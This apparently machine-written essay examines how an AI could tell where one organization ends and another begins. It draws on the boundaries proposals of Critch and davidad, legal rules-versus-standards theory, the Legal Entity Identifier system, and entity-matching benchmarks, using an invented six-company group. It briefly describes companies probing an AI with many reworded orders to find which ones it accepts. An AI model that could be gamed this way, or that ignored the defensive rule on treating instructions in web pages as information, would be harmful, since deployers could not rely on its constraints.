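# Legal entity, ownership or function: how an AI could tell where an organization begins and ends

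## What it means for an AI to respect an organization

A boundary constraint is an instruction that an AI can apply only if it knows where one organization ends and another begins. Examples are "stay out of other companies' computers unless they let you in" and "do no business with this company." Both are fairly easy to follow when the company is a bakery with one owner and one shop. But a large business usually consists of many companies that own parts of one another, share staff and software, and sign contracts under different names. An AI dealing with such a business needs a test for what counts as one organization before it can follow either instruction.

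Lawyers have long needed tests for where an organization begins and ends, to settle who owes a debt or a tax and whom a sanction covers. Some AI safety researchers came to the same question while looking for a short description of what a powerful AI should leave alone. They began with cells and human bodies rather than companies.

### The boundaries proposal

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that game theory and utility theory lack the concept of a boundary, on which every living system depends. He defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall of a local computer network or a national border. He means something firmer than a social norm, because the system's own opinion should not entirely determine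 where the boundary lies.

Much of Critch's argument is about bargaining. Theories of bargaining often predict a deal by comparing it with what each side would get if the talks failed, and they treat that fallback as fixed. In practice, each side can often damage the other's fallback, so it stays fixed only if something protects it. For many people, that protection is a home they can return to. Critch would look first for a physical barrier around each party, then for a social convention that protects the barrier, and if neither exists, for a convention the parties would have accepted before they knew which side they would be on. Critch concludes that, with AI, human survival depends heavily on whether certain boundaries hold, including those around bodies, minds, territory and computer networks. Critch later defined boundaries mathematically, in terms of the information that leaks across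 them.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made boundaries part of a larger safety plan backed by about £50 million from the British government. Because human values are hard to write down, davidad (2023) proposes in *A list of core AI safety problems* to specify the absence of a catastrophe instead, plus perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water. This requires a list of features that people can understand, chosen so that an AI that keeps them all near zero will very probably leave humanity alive. Boundary violations are his favoured candidates for the list. He set out the plan in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but according to a later note at the top of that draft, the thesis of his government programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely superseded it.

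Chris Lakin, who has helped organize workshops on boundaries, wrote much of the material explaining the idea. When Lakin (2023), in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, presented it as a minimal morality for the first AI systems, davidad commented that this was a good description of his "current best hope". Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, suggests that an agent is safe, for the most part, when its boundary stays intact. This is appealing because an AI could respect a bacterium or a person without working out what either one wants. Lakin presents the idea as only a bare minimum, since an intact boundary keeps you alive and in charge of what is inside it but doesn't guarantee anything good from the world outside.

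Defining a violation is harder. A reader of Lakin's essay listed some awkward cases, and davidad answered each one. In his account, a boundary divides a simplified causal model of the world rather than physical space. People in the model affect one another through ordinary channels such as sight and speech. An act violates the boundary when it makes this model predict worse than one in which influence can cross anywhere. Distracting somebody by talking probably isn't a violation, but sealing somebody inside their house with concrete probably is, since in the model people can walk out into the street. Withholding a cure is not a violation, and destroying somebody's food supply almost surely isn't either, which is why davidad also wants tasks like the clean-water one. He says "maybe" to advertising and concedes that this is a weak point.

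Applied to a company, the same reasoning would allow a rival's AI to undercut the company's prices or refuse to supply it, but not to read the company's mail with a stolen password. Outsiders normally get a company's records through its staff, its website or a court, and a break-in bypasses all three.

### Institutions, more tentatively

However, nobody in this group of writers has worked out that extension, and they are noticeably less sure about institutions than about persons. In the published dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) agree that the boundaries at issue are those around beings who matter morally, "namely humans". They would add plants and animals to some degree, and then "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Davidad answers the whole summary with "yes, to first order". He says he wants to formalize injunctions against doing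 harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

Critch goes a little further, including states and separated social groups in the list of examples, though not companies, and describing a workplace as a kind of living system made up of people and their conventions for interacting. Critch also prefers the term "living systems" to "agents", partly so that it covers a country whose government is at odds with itself. In a plan for the company Encultured AI, quoted in Lakin's (2023) *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch expects the principles for respecting boundaries to be simple enough to carry over between species and "scales of organization".

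There is a decent reason to include institutions among the things whose boundaries an AI should respect. A reader of Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) objected that someone could starve a person by emptying the local supermarkets, without touching that person's boundary. Lakin replied that this would probably violate the farmer's boundary. On that view, people are protected from starvation partly because other people's property is protected, and companies own much of the property that keeps people alive.

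But an institution's boundary differs in kind from skin. One commenter on Lakin and davidad's dialogue pointed out that the boundaries of property and communities depend on culture, local law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several possible ones. The commenter saw this as an advantage because developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. That approach fits awkwardly with Critch's wish for something more than a norm. In Critch's order of search, a company's boundary is mostly convention, with little physical barrier.

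Another reader asked about a fully remote company, whose only coherent boundaries seem to be the bodies of the people who work for it. Lakin replied by referring to computer security. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) describes a system in which encryption ensures that only the processes that need to read or change a resource can do so, and calls the result a computational membrane. This gives the remote company a boundary of sorts, but that boundary encloses whatever one administrator manages, and a single login system may serve several companies. A third reader thought that every group whose members act together has its own membrane, from a friendship or a party up to a company or a city. That would give the AI far too many boundaries to choose from, so the reader wanted a weighting in which individual humans count most.

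In Davidad's example, an AI that protected boundaries too zealously would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even though the patient had agreed to it. So there has to be some procedure for letting others in, which for Critch begins with asking permission. Permission is harder to establish for a company than for a patient, because a company consents through its officers, and the officers of a parent company may say yes for a subsidiary whose own officers nobody has asked. Some crossings are proper without consent, as when a tax inspector arrives with a warrant. The AI also cannot simply take each organization's word for where its boundary runs. Lakin, in reply to the awkward cases, warned that if you let other agents tell you this, "you can get mugged too easily".

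The broadest objection in the discussion of Lakin's essay on safety is that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. That may well be right for people, and davidad partly concedes it by relying on extra tasks. Less depends on the definition for organizations, because an AI that keeps out of a company's systems has to know whose systems they are but doesn't have to guarantee the company's survival.

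### Entities, groups, ownership and control

A legal entity is a company or other body that the law treats as a person able to own property, make contracts and be sued. A company becomes one when someone registers it. Its debts are then ordinarily its own, so a supplier it fails to pay usually cannot collect from its shareholders. A brand or a branch office is not a separate legal entity.

A corporate group is a parent company and the legal entities it owns or controls. The group is generally not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract. Each contract has to name a particular company within the group. This matters for an AI because the name in an email signature is often the name of the group.

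Ownership of a company is divided into shares, so it can be measured as a percentage. Control is the power to decide important matters, such as who sits on the board or whether to sell the business. People tend to confuse the two because more than half the votes normally brings control. Ownership and control differ when some shares carry more votes than others, when a contract gives decisions to a lender or a customer, or when there is one large shareholder and many small ones who never vote together.

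Five tests of what counts as one organization are available:

- Under the registration test, each registered legal entity counts as one organization.
- Under the ownership test, entities count as one organization when one owns at least a stated share of the other.
- Under the control test, entities count as one organization when one can decide the other's important matters, whatever share it owns.
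- Under the integration test, entities count as one organization when they operate as one, through shared staff, systems, money or management.
- Under the agency test, a collective counts as an organization when it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them as a unit.

The registration test uses boundaries the law has already drawn, much as the commenter on the dialogue recommended. The integration test is closer to Critch's idea of a layer that separates a system from its surroundings. The agency test might well exclude Critch's example of a country with a divided government. Tests that are easier for an AI to check also tend to be easier for a company to get around.

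### Alder and five other companies

An invented example shows where the tests disagree. It has six companies, each of them a separate legal entity.

- Alder is the parent.
- Birch belongs 60% to Alder.
- Cedar belongs exactly 50% to Birch.
- Dogwood belongs 30% to Alder, and its other 70 shareholders hold 1% each.
- Elm has no shares in Alder's hands, but it sells only to Alder, runs on Alder's computers and takes orders from Alder's managers.
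- Fir belongs on paper to a nominee, a person who appears on the record as owner on behalf of someone else, and here the someone else is Alder.

Under the registration test, these are clearly six organizations. The other tests all leave room for argument. Birch is the easiest case because Alder owns a majority of it. Cedar is borderline because Birch's 50% holding meets a threshold of "at least 50%" but not one of "more than 50%". Someone also has to decide whether Alder's stake in Cedar is all of Birch's 50% or only 60% of it, which is 30%. Alder's stake in Dogwood is also 30%, but no other shareholder there has more than 1%, so the same percentage may give Alder quite different amounts of power. A test based on shares would never include Elm, but it would immediately include Fir if the record were true.

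### Whose consent, and whom to refuse

Boundary constraints come in two kinds. A protective constraint forbids the AI to intrude on an organization without its consent. The boundaries proposal would produce this kind if it were extended to institutions. An exclusion constraint forbids the AI to serve or deal with certain organizations. Exclusion constraints come from sanctions, export controls and the terms on which AI companies sell their products. If anything, they work against davidad's third injunction, because an AI that refuses to deal with a company also shuts out the people who work there.

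Suppose first that the constraint is protective, and Alder consents to an AI's entry. The AI may certainly enter Alder's own systems. Alder could probably replace Birch's directors with people who would also consent, but it has not done so, and the owners of the other 40% of Birch may have good reason to keep Alder's AI out of Birch's accounts. Elm is more exposed, because an AI inside Alder's computers may already be among Elm's files. Under a wide reading of "organization", a parent's refusal therefore protects its subsidiary from a stranger's AI, but the parent's consent exposes the subsidiary too.

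Now suppose that an exclusion constraint bars Alder. If the AI refuses only the company registered as Alder, the next order can come from Fir, with the nominee's name on it, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. If it refuses all six, Dogwood loses the service. That punishes its small shareholders, who together own 70% of it and may have had no part in whatever got Alder barred.

Organizations generally want protective constraints to cover them and exclusion constraints not to, so the same managers may argue for opposite boundaries within a week. Alder's managers would like Elm to count as part of Alder when a competitor's AI starts looking through Elm's order book, but as an independent supplier when a ban on Alder takes effect. In both cases, the managers hold much of the evidence that would settle the question, including contracts, staff lists and logs of who gave orders to whom.

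## Why precise tests are gamed and vague tests are costly

A ban on Alder alone would be easy to evade, so its author could extend it to "any company in which Alder owns at least 50 percent." Lawyers call this a rule, because its author fixes its content before anyone acts. The author could instead extend the ban to "any company over which Alder has substantial influence." This is a standard, whose content somebody settles case by case. Alder's managers can often evade the rule by selling a few shares. The standard is harder to evade, but nobody can tell them or the AI with much confidence whether it covers Dogwood.

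### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards, which he distinguished by when the law's content is worked out. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature has already worked out how fast is too fast. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard because a court works that out afterwards. Somebody has to do this work either way, so the costs depend on who does it and how many times.

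Rules cost more to create than standards, because lawmakers have to investigate the conduct before they can fix a number, but standards cost more to apply. If the law bans "excessive" speed instead of setting a limit, a driver's lawyer has to predict what a court will think excessive, which is harder than looking up a limit, and the court has to decide what the standard means as well as what the driver did. That extra cost recurs with every case, while lawmakers pay the extra cost of a rule only once, so rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar.

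Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what the law requires, more of them do, and their conduct comes closer to what lawmakers wanted. Under a standard, many people will guess, and some will be too cautious and others too bold. A standard can also become a rule. Once a court has held that a 30% stake is substantial influence, later courts can follow that ruling instead of working out the question again.

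Some invented numbers show where the break-even point lies. Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to write and $200 to apply, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $5,000 to apply, because people have to gather evidence and argue about it. For n cases, the totals are:

- rule: $500,000 + $200n
- standard: $20,000 + $5,000n

The rule costs $480,000 more at the start but saves $4,800 a case, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 100 cases.

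Rules cost less than a standard only if the cases are similar. If 300 disputes fall into 30 kinds, and each kind needs its own $500,000 investigation, the rules cost about $15 million and the standard about $1.5 million. Checking customers' owners against a list is a frequent task that varies little. Whether a supplier like Elm really runs as part of its customer comes up less often, and the answer depends on different facts each time.

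### Rules that cover too much or too little

This arithmetic leaves out wrong answers. In *Playing by the Rules*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explained why rules are bound to produce some. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to keep customers from being annoyed and puts up a sign that reads "No dogs allowed." The sign rests on the generalization that dogs tend to cause annoyance. It is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a customer who shouts.

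In Schauer's account, the sign is a rule only if the waiter turns away even the quiet dog. A waiter who asked each time whether this particular dog would annoy anyone would be applying the reason for the rule, and the sign would make no difference. Schauer says an owner might want the quiet dog turned away because rules allocate power. The owner may trust the generalization more than the waiter's judgment, and may accept some silly results in return. Somebody who distrusts an AI's judgment, or the honesty of the people who supply its facts, could reasonably make the same choice.

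A 50% ownership rule errs in both directions. It misses Elm, in which Alder owns nothing. It would also include a company in which Alder owns 60%, even if a shareholders' agreement let the other owners make every decision.

Kaplow thinks people blame rules for a fault that comes from simplicity. A rule can be as detailed as its drafter likes, with exceptions for guide dogs and for shareholders' agreements, and a court can apply a standard crudely. He is right about the logic, but the drafter has to work out the detail before knowing which parts of it will matter.

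Errors can change the break-even point a lot. If the rule gives the wrong answer in an extra 3% of cases compared with the standard, and each error does $100,000 of harm, the extra errors cost an average of $3,000 a case. The rule's saving shrinks from $4,800 to $1,800 a case, and it now needs about 267 cases to pay for itself. At 5%, the extra errors cost $5,000 a case, which is more than the rule saves, so it never pays for itself.

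### Planning around a rule

David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) gives a reason to expect that percentage to rise. Lawmakers usually do well to ignore rare cases when they write a rule, because mistakes about rare cases do little harm. This doesn't work in tax, because if the law undertaxes a rare transaction, advisers will find it and sell it to their clients, and it won't stay rare. Lawmakers then patch the rule, the advisers study the patch, and the tax code gets longer.

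Weisbach's remedy is to back the rules with a standard, such as a provision that lets the tax authority disregard a transaction that fits the words of the law but defeats its purpose. The standard can reach schemes that nobody foresaw, so the ordinary rules can stay fairly simple. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) comes close to the first half of this argument, accepting that complexity may be unavoidable where parties devise schemes around simple commands.

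Birch owns exactly 50% of Cedar, so it could take Cedar outside an "at least 50 percent" rule by selling one share to a friend. An AI that applied the rule perfectly would then serve Cedar. Under a "substantial influence" test, the sale would change almost nothing, because the same people would still be running the company.

However, standards may be less accurate than Weisbach's argument requires. Choi (2023), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, points out that tax shelters and some widely accepted tax strategies both claim benefits beyond the purpose of any particular provision, so a judge who looks only at purposes and general principles can't tell them apart. Choi would add either explicit policy judgments or fixed doctrines for reading statutes, and the second is partly a return to rules. An AI would face the same difficulty if Birch sold 10% of Cedar and kept an option to buy the stake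 back. Birch might need the cash or might be dodging the ban, and the purpose of the ban might not settle which sales are acceptable.

Another argument for vagueness depends on what people learn from weak enforcement. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models a state that sometimes lacks the resources to enforce its laws. If the state ignores clear breaches of a rule, people can tell that it is weak, and some of them break the law with impunity. If it fails to enforce a standard, people are less sure that it is weak, and that doubt may keep them compliant. The doubt would probably help an AI less than it helps a state, because a company could soon resolve it by sending the AI the same order under a thousand slightly different descriptions and seeing which ones it accepts.

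### Are precise rules more certain?

Weisbach's argument still leaves rules with the advantage of predictability. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, disputes that advantage in *Making Tax Law More Certain* (2003). He agrees that rules are more certain when the conduct is simple and stable and not much money is at stake. But he thinks broad principles are more certain when the conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved.

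Braithwaite is concerned with the certainty of a whole body of law. A number is more precise than a phrase like "substantial influence," but as lawmakers patch loopholes, the rules start to overlap and conflict, and a well-paid adviser can use one to defeat another. Each rule may be clear while the result depends on which one the court applies. All of his conditions hold for a large corporate group, and none hold for a bakery with one owner.

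Braithwaite also had evidence from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors using 31 broad standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors using hundreds of detailed ones. The American inspectors couldn't check every standard, so different inspectors looked at different things. This evidence applies poorly to AI, which can check every item without getting tired. The tax argument applies better, because reading rules faster doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

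Braithwaite would keep detailed rules and add principles to guide their interpretation. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, agrees that this combination can make the law simpler and more certain, but warns that broad anti-abuse provisions are notoriously difficult to apply, particularly where the legislation is already long and detailed. He also questions whether a tax authority can legitimately increase pressure on a taxpayer based on its own reading of an unclear law before any court has endorsed that reading. An AI that turned Dogwood away based on its own view of "substantial influence" would raise the same problem, and Dogwood might not be able to challenge the decision in court.

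### Whether cheap prediction removes the choice

If standards are burdensome because people struggle to predict and apply them, a machine that makes prediction easier should help. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes a modest version of this argument, in which better legal search and prediction reduce the uncertainty of standards and so encourage lawmakers and courts to use more of them.

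Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, go much further and expect the choice between rules and standards to become unnecessary. In their scheme, lawmakers state a goal, and machines translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. When someone faces a legal choice, the machine sends them the command that fits, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard. A driver, for example, would no longer have to interpret "reasonable speed", because the dashboard would show a speed limit that changed with the rain and the traffic.

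AI does lower several of Kaplow's costs. It can cheaply look up a command, apply it to facts it already has and estimate what a court would decide. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of applying both forms by 99%, to $2 a case under the rule and $50 under the standard. The rule then saves only $48 a case, so it needs 10,000 cases rather than 100 to pay for itself. This favours standards, much as the modest version predicts. But AI can also do the research that makes rules expensive to write. If the cost of writing falls by 99% as well, the break-even point returns to 100 cases.

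The harm from mistakes doesn't fall in the same way. A rule that errs in 3% more cases still adds an average of $3,000 of harm per case, far more than the $48 saved. If the AI makes more mistakes with the standard than with the rule, the same arithmetic favours the rule just as strongly. Once both are nearly free to apply, the choice depends mostly on which one gives fewer wrong answers when people try to game it. That depends partly on how well AI systems apply each one, which researchers can test by experiment.

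Micro-directives look less promising for a ban on Alder than for traffic. The machine would need information about who gives orders at Elm, which Alder's managers have good reason to hide. It would also need past cases to learn from. A great many traffic accidents are recorded, but courts have ruled on far fewer companies arranged like Elm, and a company that restructures to escape a ban will try not to resemble those that failed.

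Somebody also has to state the law's goal, and both authors have since accepted that lawmakers would have to do this far more precisely than they ever have, and that the technology can't do it for them. If the ban on Alder is meant to keep a technology out of Alder's hands, it could spare Dogwood as long as Alder can't get at what Dogwood buys, but if it is meant to cut Alder's income, it probably can't spare Dogwood, because 30% of Dogwood's dividends go to Alder.

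Micro-directives also don't stop companies from planning at the edges, because a micro-directive is a rule again by the time it reaches a company. If Cedar gets a refusal, changes one contract and then gets an acceptance, it has found an edge. A catalogue of millions of commands has many edges, though each may be harder to find than the 50% line.

Another difficulty is fairness between companies. *The Death of Law* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) examines the case for replacing crude general laws with norms computed for each person. Under a general law, Elm can point to a competitor with the same ownership and ask why the AI served it. If the AI instead computes a separate command for every company from hundreds of facts, no two companies are quite alike, and Elm will have trouble showing that the AI made a mistake in its case.

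### What AI developers have chosen

AI companies face this choice when they write instructions for their models. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. Its main objection, which is close to Schauer's, is that rules don't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

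Anthropic also mentions a problem that Kaplow does not, which is that training a model on a narrow rule may change how it behaves in general. If a model learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did the person no good, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about helping.

The constitution still contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic's reasons are that some errors are too severe to leave to judgment, and that people would have an incentive to manipulate a model without firm commitments. The prohibitions apply only in flagrant cases, and judgment governs the unclear ones. This keeps the prohibitions from covering many cases they shouldn't, but it gives anyone who wants to get past one a reason to make their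 case look unclear.

OpenAI relies more on explicit instructions in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It also starts from general goals, including helping people and minimizing harm, but considers them too broad to settle cases where they conflict. The document therefore ranks instructions by their source. A few rules at the top, mostly prohibitions, bind every developer and user, while the guidelines at the bottom apply only when the user doesn't seem to want something else. OpenAI keeps the top level small because so many different people build on its models. It illustrates many of its instructions with sample conversations, which work a little like Kaplow's precedents.

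Neither document contains a test of where one organization ends and another begins. The nearest thing in Anthropic's is a functional distinction between operators, who build products on the model, and users. Which one someone is depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. Anthropic also wants Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Those third parties could well be companies, but the constitution gives no way to decide whether Birch is a third party when Alder is the customer.

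Both developers tell their models to treat instructions in a web page or document as information rather than as orders. A notice on Elm's server stating that Elm belongs to Alder would therefore be evidence that the model could doubt. For a protective constraint, the model therefore applies something like a standard, unless the business that deploys it writes its own rule.

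## The registration test: company registers, identifiers and matching

The simplest rule a business could give its AI is the registration test. The AI looks up a name in a company register, confirms that the entry belongs to the company it is dealing with, and returns the identifier in that entry. Two names count as one organization if and only if they lead to the same identifier, so nobody has to judge how much influence is substantial.

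Confirming a match is usually the hard step. Suppose an order arrives from "Alder Group". A corporate group has no register entry of its own, so a search might turn up Alder, a dormant company called Alder Group Services, and an unrelated Alder in another country. A company number on the order would probably show which company is meant. If the order gives only the name, the AI has to compare addresses, directors and any other details it has, or ask.

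### What a company register shows

To form a company, its founders file documents with a public registrar. Requirements vary by country, but the documents usually give the company's name, legal form, official address and first directors, and often its first shareholders. The registrar adds a date and a number. Registration creates the legal entity, so the register can hardly be wrong about whether Birch is a separate legal person from Alder.

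The rest of the entry is weaker evidence. Many registrars check that the forms are complete and that no other company has the name, but they don't visit the address to see whether anybody works there. They generally don't ask who gives orders to the staff or whose computers the company uses. The directors and owners on file may be standing in for other people, and a company that has moved may be slow to report it.

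Company names and numbers are also unique only within one register. Two countries can each have a company called Alder with the same number, so an AI has to store the name of the register along with the number. This is awkward for anyone who deals with companies in many countries.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted a single way to identify the parties to financial transactions in any country. The International Organization for Standardization, or ISO, published a standard for one in 2012, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The system's overseer is the Regulatory Oversight Committee, or ROC, a group of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. It describes the 20 characters of an LEI as follows:

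- Characters 1 to 4 identify the organization that first issued the code.
- Characters 5 and 6 are zeros.
- Characters 7 to 18 belong to the entity and have no meaning of their own.
- Characters 19 and 20 are check digits, which catch typing errors.

Docs.rs, a website that hosts software documentation, gives the BBC's LEI as 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24. The method for checking it comes from ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2019):

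1. Replace each letter with two digits, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The I becomes 18, the B becomes 11, and the whole code becomes 5493000181125323026350202124.
2. Divide that number by 97.
3. If the remainder is 1, as it is here, the code is well formed.

The issuer calculates the check digits by putting 00 in place of the 24, dividing by 97 and subtracting the remainder, 74, from 98. If a clerk types K instead of the final L, the remainder is 95 and software can reject the code. However, anyone can do this arithmetic, so a made-up code can pass, and the AI still has to look the code up.

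The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit set up in 2014, runs the system and publishes the data for free. It accredits the issuers, which charge each entity a fee and must check its details against a business register or legal documents. An entity may hold only one LEI and keeps it when it changes issuer. No issuer may give that code to anyone else, even after the entity has closed. The record includes what GLEIF calls the "who is who" data: the entity's official name, its addresses, its legal form and, where there is one, its number in the local register.

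GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counted 3,390,204 LEI records from 39 issuers in July 2026. Issuers had marked only 6,466 as duplicates, or about 0.2%, so the rule of one code per entity seems to hold well. But 1,187,480 records, or 35%, had lapsed, meaning the entity had not renewed its registration and nobody had rechecked the details on the yearly schedule. GLEIF still gave the data an average quality score of 99.99, because the score depends on whether the files pass its own checks, such as those for completeness and consistency. Outsiders can also challenge particular records, and about two thirds of the challenges closed that month led to a change.

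A lapsed record may still be accurate, and the company may be healthy. Renewal rates vary widely by country. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), which covers the second quarter, gives a renewal rate of 89.8% for Japan and a non-renewal rate of 97.8% for China. An AI that refused every company with a lapsed LEI would turn away nearly all Chinese holders, for a reason that has little to do with any individual company. GLEIF also reports that public sources fully confirm the "who is who" data for 87.9% of LEIs. For most of the others, at least part of the record relies on what the entity says about itself.

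### Who owns whom

Since 2017 GLEIF has also collected "who owns whom" data, which might help connect the registration test to the ownership test. Each LEI holder reports its direct and ultimate parents. A parent here is a company that consolidates the entity, meaning it includes the entity's finances in its own group accounts.

Some 99% of holders had reported by the end of June 2026, but few of them named anybody. As GLEIF breaks down the answers about direct parents, 4% of entities named a parent with an LEI, 4% had a parent without one, 3% withheld the information as non-public, and 89% reported no parent under this definition. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists the permitted reasons for not naming a parent:

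- A human being controls the entity, with no company in between.
- The companies that control the entity do not have to consolidate it.
- No known person controls the entity, for example because many different shareholders own it.
- The parent has no LEI and does not agree to get one.
- The information is non-public, because a law or contract prevents disclosure, the parent has not consented, or disclosure would do harm.

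The non-public reasons used to have five codes. Since March 2022 they have shared one, so an outsider can no longer tell whether a law forbade disclosure or the company thought it would be harmful. An entity that withholds this information can still get and renew an LEI.

So the 89% is not a count of independent companies. In the invented example, Birch would probably name Alder. Fir could report that a human being controls it, since its shares are in a nominee's name, and Dogwood might report that no known person does. Cedar's answer would depend on whether Birch's accountants think exactly 50% amounts to control. Alder holds no shares in Elm, so Elm would be unlikely to mention Alder.

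The links that entities do report also vary in quality. Public or other documents fully support 51.2% of the direct-parent links, while 42.6% are supported only by the entity's own statement. Peixoto (2026), in *gleif_ownership*, turned the data for 1 October 2026 into a network of 170,510 links from entities to their parents. The network has a few errors that are easy to filter out, including four entities listed as their own parents and a few parents listed as owning more than 100% of a subsidiary. A bigger problem is that only 12% of the links include an ownership percentage, which a test with a 50% threshold needs. Filling the gaps means finding parents and subsidiaries from other evidence, which is a different task from looking up an identifier.

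### An identifier that software can present

LEIs are public, so anyone can put Alder's on an order. GLEIF designed the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, to prevent this. It is a digital credential that, according to GLEIF, ties together the entity's identity, an individual's identity and that individual's official role in the entity. An entity needs an ordinary LEI before it can apply to one of the issuers listed in GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*. The credential is digitally signed, and software can trace it link by link back to GLEIF. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that ISO has since extended its standard to cover the vLEI.

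GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding a link for AI agents. In its example, a company's chief financial officer gives an AI a signed mandate to exchange currencies up to a set limit and until a set date. With each payment instruction, the AI sends the whole chain, from the company's LEI through the officer's role to the mandate. Before paying, the payment provider verifies the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and checks that the transaction falls within it.

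This would show whether the software placing an order really acts for the company it names, which a name search can't do. Such a check is becoming more urgent because generative AI makes fake corporate records easier to produce, as Biometric Update's *AI generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity* points out. But nobody has yet defined the format of the mandate or a standard way for payment providers to check it, and the paper leaves open whether one AI could pass its mandate on to another. Kech (2026) argues in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that companies should adopt the organizational part now. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so he has an interest in its adoption, and his main example is a prototype from a competition. Outside GLEIF, *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) drafts a way to connect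 a protocol for AI agents to the same identifiers.

Even a finished system would not change the registration test's answers. If Fir got a valid credential, an AI could be sure that an order came from Fir, but it would learn nothing new about Alder.

### Matching records

For now, most orders come with neither a credential nor an LEI, so an AI has to work from names, addresses and bits of other data. Deciding whether two records describe the same entity is called entity resolution, and it usually has three steps.

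Candidate generation, also called blocking, reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing every LEI record with every other would take about 5.7 trillion comparisons. To avoid this, a program indexes the records by tax numbers, phone numbers, short runs of letters and other features, and compares only records that share some of them. It therefore misses any true match whose records share none of the indexed features.

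Pairwise matching then determines whether two candidate records describe the same entity. Clustering uses these results to group the records, with one group for each entity. This is difficult because the results can conflict. For example, a program may match record A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Clustering can also spread errors. If one false match joins ten records about Alder to ten records about its foreign namesake, the merged group contains 100 false pairs.

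The best public evidence on pairwise matching comes from sanctions data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions collects sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians, and its analysts decide which records belong together. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have identical names but different fathers and identity numbers. The rule-based program that OpenSanctions used still scored the match at 0.98, close to the maximum.

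The researchers compared that program with several language models, mainly by a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of claimed matches that are true, with recall, the share of true matches that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule-based program had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 99.4%, for an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored highest, at 99.0%, and the newer GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly lower.

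Always answering "same" would score an F1 of 87.0%, not far below the rules' 91.3%, because 77% of the pairs are true matches. A third of the pairs were also matched automatically. For example, when analysts decide that two records describe the same politician, the database also merges the records of the offices held, and each merger counts as another true match. If the rules and GPT-4o got all of these automatic pairs right, then on the pairs that people judged, F1 would be roughly 86% for the rules, 98% for GPT-4o and 79% for always answering "same".

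The methods also make different mistakes. The rule-based program wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different, though OpenSanctions had set it to catch every possible match and let analysts reject the false ones. GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4%. The language models tended instead to miss true matches, especially when a name appeared in two alphabets or a date was off by one. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 8% of the true matches, compared with 0.6% for the rule-based program.

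Whether a missed match or a false match is worse depends on the constraint. Under an exclusion constraint, a missed match lets a barred company place its order, so some false matches may be tolerable if somebody reviews the results. Under a protective constraint, a false match could lead an AI to take one Alder's consent as permission to enter another Alder's systems, while a missed match would often just mean asking again.

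These scores don't give the error rate of the whole test. Smith and colleagues didn't measure clustering or resistance to deliberate evasion, and companies and other organizations make up only 23% of the pairs. The sources are mostly public, so some of the records may have been in the models' training data. Small error rates also add up over a search. If an AI compares an order with ten wrong candidates and has an independent 4% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is about a third. The pairs in the collection are harder than average because blocking removed the obvious mismatches, but a search for a common company name would produce the same kind of candidate. A company number avoids most of these problems, so an AI should ask for one whenever it can.

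### Six separate organizations

If the matching goes well, the registration test finds six organizations in the invented example, whatever the shareholdings and whoever runs Elm.

For many purposes that is the right answer. If Birch signs a contract, Birch owes the money, and an AI that wants to open Birch's accounts should ask Birch's own officers. The test also keeps a ban on Alder from applying to Dogwood.

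The test is close to useless for enforcing that ban, because even if somebody adds Fir to the list, Alder's managers can register a seventh company for a fee and some paperwork. The test also doesn't help an AI that has permission to enter Alder's systems work out which files there belong to Elm.

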